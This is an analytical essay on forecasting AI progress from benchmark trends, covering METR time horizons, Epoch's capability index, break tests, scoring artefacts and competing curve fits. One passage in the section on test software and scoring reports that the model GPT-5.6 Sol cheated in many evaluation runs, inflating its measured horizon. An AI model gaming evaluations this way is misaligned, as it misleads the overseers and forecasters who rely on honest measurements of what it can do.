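Fitting the four 2025 models in the table gives a doubling time of 120 days. With s at 0.5 and independent errors, the 95% range is 77 to 273 days. That range includes both the trend since 2019 and a rate more than twice as fast, so we can't tell from these four models whether progress sped up.

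The earliest and latest models have the most influence on the fitted doubling time. With the other three models' horizons unchanged, the doubling time is 192 days if Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is at the bottom of METR's interval, and 81 days if it is at the top.

### The starting date

Forecasters also have to choose how far back to start the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the doubling time from three starting dates, on both the old and new task suites. The last column of this table extrapolates each new-suite rate from Claude Opus 4.5 to tasks of 160 working hours.

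| Models since | Old suite | New suite | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The choice of starting date moves the forecast by 17 months. It mattered much less in March 2025, when METR first published its trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that growth since 2023 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%.

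The interval for the rate since 2023 includes the long-run rate of 196 days on the old suite but not on the new one. This is some evidence of faster growth. But METR calculates these intervals by resampling tasks and runs while keeping the same models, so they don't account for the possibility that companies could have released a different set of models. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024, where one would be most useful.

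No starting date is right for every purpose. A later start gives an estimate of the current rate rather than an average that may be out of date, but the estimate is noisier. A forecaster should avoid choosing the date by looking for where the points seem to turn upward, because a line that starts there will be steep even when the turn is noise. It is safer to choose the date for a reason that does not come from the chart, such as a known change in how companies train models, or to report forecasts from several starting dates, as METR does with its rates.

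*METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats the January 2026 figures as confirming a 2024 speed-up that METR had first suggested based on six models. This is partly fair, because models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out after METR made the suggestion and are new evidence for it. But the fit still includes models that prompted the suggestion, and some of the faster rate comes from the new task suite. The post also predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Even a forecaster who accepts the faster rate may therefore have reasons not to extend it far.

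### Record-setting models

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends only to models that outscored every earlier model at release. This is sensible because a small, cheap model from 2026 may score below an expensive one from 2025 even if the best models are still improving. But the rule discards most of the data. Epoch's analysis of the ECI began with 149 models and kept 17.

The rule also favours lucky scores. Suppose several companies release equally good models, each measured with an error of standard deviation s. The best score out of two will on average be 0.56s too high, and the best out of ten 1.54s too high. If s is 0.5 doublings, going from two models to ten raises the expected record by about half a doubling, although no model is any better. If the number of models released grows each year, this effect makes the trend too steep.

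A single outlier can distort a trend more when the trend is fitted only to record-setting models than when it is fitted to all models. If an early model's score is too high, later models that are slightly better set no record and drop out of the data. The record stays flat until a model beats the inflated score, and the growth that follows looks like an acceleration. An inflated score at the end of the record makes the last stretch too steep, and there are no later models yet to correct it.

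Bootstrapping helps show whether a growth rate depends on a single model. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original models, with replacement, so some models repeat and others are left out. She finds the record-setters in the new sample, refits the trend, and repeats the process a few thousand times. Any one model is missing from more than a third of the samples. If the growth rate drops sharply whenever a particular model is missing, the trend depends on that model, and the spread of the fitted rates gives an interval that reflects this dependence. Bootstrapping cannot correct a bias that affects the whole dataset, because every new sample comes from the same scores.

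Another check is to change how the models are chosen. In April 2026 Epoch AI repeated its analysis using the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also turned the records into daily series, so that a burst of releases would not by itself look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions held under all of these choices.

### Testing for a structural break

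A structural break is a date at which the rate or form of a trend changes. Two lines always fit the data at least as closely as one, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce.

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst names a date, fits one line to all n points, and then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date. Write RSS₁ for the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between the points and the line) from the single line, and RSS₂ for the total from the two separate lines. Each line has two coefficients, a slope and an intercept, and the test statistic is

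F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − 4)].

F divides the improvement in fit per extra coefficient by the noise that remains. If there was no break, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, F follows a known distribution and, with 17 points, exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time.

That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. If she tries many dates and keeps the best one, a false alarm becomes more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates use mostly the same points, so the actual probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

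In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for searching for the break date. His sup-F test computes F at every date in the middle part of the record and compares the largest value with the distribution of largest values when there is no break. For a change in one coefficient in a long record, with the first and last 15% of dates left out, the 5% threshold rises from about 3.8 to about 8.7. An analyst who sees a bend in a chart and then runs a Chow test at that date also needs the higher threshold, because she has already searched by eye.

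### Epoch's claim of an acceleration in 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI claimed that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It fitted two lines that had to meet at the break, and tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The ratio of these slopes is 1.85, which Epoch AI rounded to 90% faster.

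Because the two-line model is more flexible than a single line, Epoch compared them using two standard criteria, the AIC and the BIC. Both measure how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better. The two-line model had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for the single line, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4. Epoch converted the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data are 5.7 times as probable under the two-line model as under the single line.

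How convincing this is depends partly on what the reader already believed. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an amateur analysis of METR's data, suggests starting from subjective odds, for example four to one in favour of a single line. Applying Epoch's Bayes factor to those odds gives 1.4 to one in favour of a break, a probability of about 59%.

The criteria also count the break date as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch searched thousands of dates to find it. Epoch did not report an F statistic, but its AIC values imply one of about 10 for the change in slope. That is well above the 5% threshold of 4.6 that would apply if Epoch had chosen April 2024 in advance, but only slightly above the 8.7 threshold for a searched date. The 8.7 threshold also assumes a long record with independent errors, which 17 record-setters do not provide.

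In Epoch's bootstrap, the two-line model scored better in 90% of samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC, so the result does not depend on one or two AI models. But the bootstrap does not measure how often a search would find a bend in data that had none, because every sample is drawn from data that already contain the bend.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how often a search for an acceleration finds one when there is none. They simulated benchmark scores for models that improved at a constant rate, then ran a method that searches for the best break date and reports an acceleration if the slope after it is sufficiently steeper than the slope before. The method gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, it found that growth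 had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold. The 38% does not carry over directly to Epoch's later test, which used different criteria, but it does show that nearly doubled growth after a break found by searching is weak evidence of acceleration on its own. Ho and colleagues recommend combining the method with other evidence.

The slower rate before April 2024 is the weakest part of the comparison. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the break. Three of those, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, appeared within eight weeks of one another in the winter of 2021–22, and the interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 94 to 127 points. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with scores from before 2023 for this reason. Refitting Epoch's published scores without those three models, with the break still in April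 2024, gives about 4.5 points a year before the break and 16 after. Removing the oldest models therefore doesn't eliminate the acceleration, but it raises the ratio of the slopes from 1.85 to about 3.6.

### When and why the trend changed

The date of the break is even less certain than its size. Epoch's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also found a break in METR's record-setters, with a median date in April 2024. Across repeated random removals of a fifth of the models, the estimated dates ranged from January 2023 (5th percentile) to May 2024 (95th percentile). Epoch's analysis of METR's data put the break in October 2024.

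This matters because people use the date to identify the cause. They usually credit reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. If the trend changed in April, something else must have started it.

The requirement that the two lines meet may explain the discrepancy. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September, two joined lines could not reproduce it and would have to begin climbing earlier to reach the higher scores. Epoch's April 2026 analysis supports this reading. Across the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models showed both a jump and growth two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

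Epoch considers the bend in METR's series consistent with the one in the ECI. Lewis points out that the same measurement artefact could produce both, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

### Growth since December 2025

Testing a claimed growth rate on new models is better than reanalyzing the old ones. In a later edition of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The increase works out to about 15 points a year, almost exactly the rate Epoch had claimed.

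The match is less impressive once we allow for error. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% range for the rate is about 7 to 23 points a year. That range includes the old rate of 8, so six months is too short to distinguish the two rates.

The next record, a score of 167 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, extends the period to nearly nine months. Growth since December is then 16 or 17 points a year, depending on whether the December record is taken as 155.1 or 154.7. If Astra's score is about as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's, the range is roughly 11 to 22 points a year, which excludes the old rate. This makes it unlikely that the faster growth was only a lucky run of scores in 2024 and 2025. The new scores don't help date the change, because all of the new models came out long after it.

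Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds results, so scores from different editions are not strictly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 in one edition to 153.1 in a later one. A one-point discrepancy over nine months changes the growth rate by about 1.4 points a year, so the difference between the claimed 15 and the later 16 or 17 is too small to count as a further acceleration.

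## How the scale and the choice of tasks shape a trend

The previous section measured growth rates in index points or doublings of task length. Both measures depend on which tasks the testers chose and how they scored them, so changing the tasks or the scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump or a slowdown.

### Percentages have no natural unit

Benchmark scores are fairly good evidence of which of two models is stronger, but poor evidence of how much stronger it is. A pupil who answers six out of ten maths questions correctly is probably better at maths than one who answers four, but this doesn't mean she is 50% better. Unlike equal rises in temperature, equal rises in a benchmark percentage don't represent equal amounts of improvement.

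A jump in a score may therefore reflect only where task difficulties cluster. Suppose the best model gains one level of skill every quarter and solves every task up to its level. Benchmark A has 60 tasks at level 3 and 10 at each of the other four levels. Benchmark B has 40 tasks at level 1, 30 at level 5 and 10 at each level in between.

| Quarter | Skill level | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
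| 1 | 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Skill rose at the same rate throughout. Yet someone who follows benchmark A would report a breakthrough in the third quarter and a slowdown after it, while someone who follows B would report slow progress until a breakthrough in the fifth.

Benchmark designers can create such clusters without meaning to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best models of the time. This filtering can fill a test with questions just beyond current models' reach, and the next generation may then gain many points at once. To tell whether a 20-point jump is a broad advance, a forecaster has to check which tasks the new model solved. If they all need the same technique, a single improvement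 may explain the whole jump.

Combining many benchmarks into one index moves the problem without removing it. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ, the logistic curve, determines how far apart scores are on the capability scale. On a benchmark with α = 1, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two units of capability, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as nearly two more. Other S-shaped curves would space the same scores differently. With the cumulative normal curve, the second gain would be three quarters of the first, and with the Cauchy curve, which flattens out much more slowly, it would be more than five times the first.

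The index would still rise over the long run with a different curve, because stronger models would still mostly score higher than weaker ones. But the gaps between neighbouring models would change, and the evidence for a modest acceleration depends on those gaps.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. If the test gives credit only when all ten steps are right, the expected score is p¹⁰. The table compares that score with two other measures of the same ability.

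| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right | Average number of wrong steps | Steps in a row with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 69 |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the all-or-nothing score hardly moves. It then goes from 11% to 90% as accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99, a smaller gain. The average number of wrong steps falls in proportion to the gain in accuracy, without a jump. The last column, which resembles a time horizon, grows faster and faster because it is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate.

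A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a low success rate can show up as zero. At p = 0.50, the model gets each step right half the time but solves only about one problem in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test with 100 problems.

The all-or-nothing score can still be the right measure. A ten-digit bank transfer number with one wrong digit is useless, so the rise from 11% to 90% is what matters for that purpose. But the jump does not show that something changed abruptly inside the models.

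### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over this error in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected many tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. If abilities really appeared this way, it would be hard to predict from small models what larger ones could do.

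Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules had produced most of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two rules. One gives credit only when an answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. When the researchers rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of symbols separating each from the correct answer, the improvement became smooth. With many more test questions, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by deliberately choosing a harsh scoring rule.

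A harsh scoring rule can create a jump, but later work showed that switching to a gentler one does not always remove it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against each model's loss instead of its size. On some tasks, models performed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a threshold and then improved, and this pattern remained under continuous scoring.

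Smooth scores can also be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Whether a model picks the right option also depends on how much probability it gives each wrong one, which is harder to forecast than the probability of the right one. Snell, Wallace and colleagues had some success predicting jumps in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Extra training on a task made the jump appear in weaker models, which let the researchers predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

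A sudden rise on a chart is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in ability until someone has rescored the same answers with a more lenient scoring rule. But the 2023 paper does not justify assuming that every jump is an artefact.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but it is still calculated from whether models pass or fail tasks. The current suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. METR bases each task's length on the times of people who completed it. These times vary by ratios more than by fixed amounts, so METR uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

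Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a graded score, and for these METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. An equivalent form is

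p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β,

so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β.

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families do not dominate. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h·(1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has none that the curve predicts Opus 4.6 will nearly always fail.

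METR computes its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Resampling families first matters because a model that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others, so treating the tasks as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

The bootstrap keeps the human times fixed, so its intervals leave out error in those times, as METR acknowledges. Witkin objects to this omission because he considers the human times the weakest part of the data.

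### Whether the method builds in the exponential

Some critics argue that this procedure nearly guarantees an exponential trend. They first note that recent points rest on little data. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for most of 2025. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and many tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which companies have their own reasons to train on. A company could raise its model's horizon considerably by getting it to solve one or two more of them.

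The logistic curve can also fit badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long and none of those between two and four hours. The failures on the longer tasks pulled the fitted curve down to a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model solved most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

The critics' most interesting point is that one can recover the horizons almost perfectly from each model's overall percentage of tasks solved, without knowing which tasks it solved. This follows from the mathematics if every model has the same β. Write S for the observed success rate on a task, p for the predicted rate and w for the task's weight. The best-fitting h is then the one for which

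Σ w(S − p) = 0,

that is, the one that makes the predicted total score equal the observed total. Two models with the same weighted total get the same horizon, even if one did better on short tasks and the other on long ones. METR's own check on held-out task families favoured a shared β, so in the version of the method that predicts best, the horizon is simply the total score on a different scale.

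The change of scale greatly affects how large the progress looks. On the original suite, o3 solved about 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. METR estimated their time horizons on that suite at 94, 138 and 289 minutes. A reader could describe the same seven months of progress as a gain of nine percentage points in success rate or as a tripling of the time horizon.

METR's defenders have a good answer to criticism of the logistic curve, because other curves give the same trend. One METR researcher replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. If task lengths were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, no curve would be needed. For a model that solved 75% of the tasks, one could take the length that 75% of the tasks fall below.

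The method also doesn't determine when models come out. The formula contains no dates, and METR fits each model separately. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the original suite doubled 1.6 times in about seven months. If Claude Opus 4.5 had come out two years after o3, the doubling time would have been 15 months instead of four and a half. The method turns a higher score into a longer horizon, but companies could have raised their scores more slowly or less regularly.

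The exponential trend depends on the assumption that task length belongs on a logarithmic scale. METR deliberately built a suite of tasks that take from seconds to many hours, and on such a suite a steady gain in the percentage solved becomes exponential growth in hours. One argument for the scale is that complex tasks consist of simpler ones. If a program contains several modules and each module several functions, each level multiplies the time needed. But the argument applies to people too. A student who steadily improves at programming would also complete tasks whose length grows exponentially, yet few people would say that her ability grows exponentially.

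The choice of scale matters a great deal for claims about how much better models have become. If capability were proportional to task length, the step from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to Opus 4.6's 719 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The scale matters less for forecasts of dates. A forecast that models will complete 160-hour tasks in 2027 is about task length, so it can be right or wrong whatever the true units of capability are.

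### When errors in human times change the slope

The scale also depends on whose working time it measures, and one case shows that this can change the growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For models released in 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks.

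Most of the gap could come from how long the tasks are assumed to take humans. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which fits the estimate. If the estimates are too short only for easy tasks, they lower the horizons of weak models but not those of strong ones. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 times on METR's tasks.

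METR's human times could contain an error of this kind, but its direction is unclear. Contractors given issues from one of METR's own software projects took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Witkin argues that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, so using their times would shorten the long end of the scale and flatten the trend. He adds that METR paid its testers by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. However, METR counts only successful human attempts, and people who finish a hard task tend to be quick, so the recorded lengths of long tasks may be too short and the trend too flat.

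Contractor times may still be the right ones for predicting what AI can do. On the issues from METR's project, models succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times and less often than expected from the maintainers' times. A five-hour horizon is then a reasonable guide to which tasks a model can do, but it overstates how much of an experienced employee's day the model could replace.

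The choice of tasks can also change the level of a trend without changing its slope. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. After accounting for task length, each extra sign lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that the trend is not limited to clean tasks. However, none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 signs, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

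### How far the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 moves

Choices like these matter most for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The best models fail few of its tasks, so the estimate depends more on the assumptions behind the curve. In March 2026, METR published a detailed check of how much the results depend on its choices. The table shows the effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

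| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Use one steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Surprisingly, the third row shows that giving the model credit for tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon. When the fitted curve predicts 99.9% success on a trivial task and the model fails, the penalty is about ten times that for a failure at 50%. The fit reduces such penalties by making the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point out towards longer tasks. When those failures are counted as successes, the curve steepens, the 50% horizon falls by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.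 METR also tried curves that tolerate occasional failures on easy tasks, and methods that assume no particular curve. The resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of about 1.5.

A logistic curve with a single steepness predicted best in METR's test on held-out task families. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon 30% below the published one, which comes from a different version.

The drop on private tasks comes from very few results. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems. Opus 4.5 solved four of these in at most half of its attempts. Opus 4.6 solved three of those four every time and the other in 86% of attempts. For most other models, removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%.

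Training on published solutions is one possible explanation. Witkin checked 35 of the original suite's task families and found 11 with public solutions and 10 more with public tasks. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation, which these tasks require. If so, the gain is real, but on this suite an advance in one kind of work produced a much longer estimate of the model's general time horizon.

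The correction for noise is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, since some rank among the longest because of an error. METR added more noise to the data, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to data with no noise. This lowered the horizon by 36% on average, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

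All of these figures lie inside the published interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours, so none of them shows that METR's estimate was wrong. But every change in the table lowers the estimate, and most affect older models much less, so they would flatten the end of the trend. This makes the jump at Opus 4.6 weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears from the headline figure. The rise from minutes to hours since 2023 is still far too large for any of these choices to explain.

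### Test software and scoring rules

A model's score also depends on the software that runs the test, including the agent program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. When METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026, it ran the original tasks on both the old and new systems. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The gain from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore 30% on the old system and 110% on the new one. The changes in the two models' horizons are well within the error bars, but a reader who saw the figures from only one system would not know the gain was so uncertain.

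Partial credit also changes the estimated horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours with graded scores and about one hour with pass-or-fail scores. METR thinks graded scoring gets more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstates recent models' horizons, because an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level performance in half of all attempts.

The way cheating is scored can affect a trend more than the scale or the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model with the unusually high rate of detected cheating, has a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated, with stricter rules giving lower figures. The highest and lowest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is about 20 months of progress at METR's estimated rate since 2023. The two higher figures are also far beyond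 the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. If the model were added to a trend line, the choice of scoring rule would therefore determine the conclusion.

Such gaps can arise without any cheating, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which people can solve every environment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The higher score indicates what Astra can do with the best available support, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure for a trend across companies.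 A chart that used 99.9% for Astra and standard scores for earlier models would count the 37 points gained from better software as progress between models. It would also make the benchmark look saturated, although more than a third of the score remains to be gained on the standard test.

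## Different curves through the same points

Forecasters who accept METR's tasks and scoring still have to choose which curve to extend. METR uses an exponential. Some analysts have fitted S-shaped curves to the same results and concluded that progress may soon level off. Others have fitted curves that rise faster than any exponential and become infinite within a few years. Most of these curves pass close to METR's existing results, so those results give little reason to prefer one curve over another.

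### Why the curves start out alike

As the horizon h gets longer, its growth rate stays constant on an exponential curve and keeps rising on a hyperbola. On a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, the growth rate falls as h approaches a ceiling L.

- Exponential: dh/dt = k·h
- Logistic: dh/dt = k·h·(1 − h/L)
- Hyperbolic: dh/dt = k·h^(1 + 1/q), where q is a positive constant

While h is a small fraction of L, the bracket in the logistic equation is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it is a fraction f below the exponential it started on, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% lower. The gap reaches one doubling only at half the ceiling, the inflection point where the curve stops getting steeper. The usual error in a METR estimate is also one doubling, so forecasters can rarely detect the bend from a single result before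 that point.

This makes a ceiling very hard to estimate in advance. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in the early data can produce very different estimated ceilings. METR also argues that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That argument is weaker, because steady growth rules out a ceiling near today's horizons but not one ten times higher.

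The hyperbola h = A/(T − t)^q becomes infinite at date T, and each doubling takes 2^(−1/q) times as long as the one before. With q = 3, a seven-month doubling is followed by one that takes 5.6 months. The doubling times between successive METR models have varied between 50 and 188 days, so this speed-up would be hard to see at first.

### Four curves in one reanalysis

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four curves on equal terms. Each describes how models' ability might change over time. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a trend through the estimates. The reanalysis does both steps at once, using a method from educational testing. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's chance of success on a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs,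 although tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power-law curve can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve flattens out. The table shows when the 50% horizon crosses two thresholds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
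| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

On the linear curve, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. At that rate, it would reach 160 hours, the length of a working month, roughly a year before the curve's date for one-month tasks. The post probably counts a month as about 730 calendar hours.

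All four curves fit the past about equally well. The post scores each curve by how probable it makes each observation, given all the others. The scores are sums of log probabilities, and they differ by at most about 6 points. Adding METR's older models shrank the gap to about 3, although a single smooth curve then fit poorly around a visible kink in the trend.

But this check tests how well a curve fills gaps in the data, not how well it forecasts. If one of GPT-5's results is missing, the fit still includes its other results and those of later models. Two curves can fill such gaps equally well and still give dates years apart. For a 125-year horizon, the linear and quadratic intervals overlap by only nine months. Each interval also assumes that its own curve is right and that the human times contain no error, so even the combined range is probably too narrow.

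The fitted power-law curve accelerated, which the author takes as evidence against slower-than-exponential growth, at least among power-law curves. But the saturating curve, which does slow down, fits the data just as well. The author also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite at some date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

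The post's other main claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, is less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gives about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for one of typical difficulty. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, and the post's author withdrew the statement that METR's method was about typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths were only estimated, because those estimates add noise and only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have human completion times.

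All four curves also depend on the assumed link between human time and difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line assumed for that link with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In the fitted curve, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. If that is right, models whose ability improved steadily would get through that range quickly, and the horizon would seem to accelerate and then slow down.

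Leading models crossed that stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024. Some of the bend in METR's trend may therefore come from the tasks, though this would not explain why horizons kept doubling quickly after passing 30 minutes. The reanalysis had judged the straight line good enough, but Fithian has the stronger evidence because the new horizon estimates did better in cross-validation, in which the analyst fits the model to part of the data and scores its predictions of the rest.

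### An S-shaped fit to 15 models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. Their fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published.

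They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · [1 + γ₂ · r(t)].

Here b is the capability of the underlying language model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for reasoning models. Both follow logistic curves, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. According to this explanation, base capability levelled off once larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning kept the total rising.

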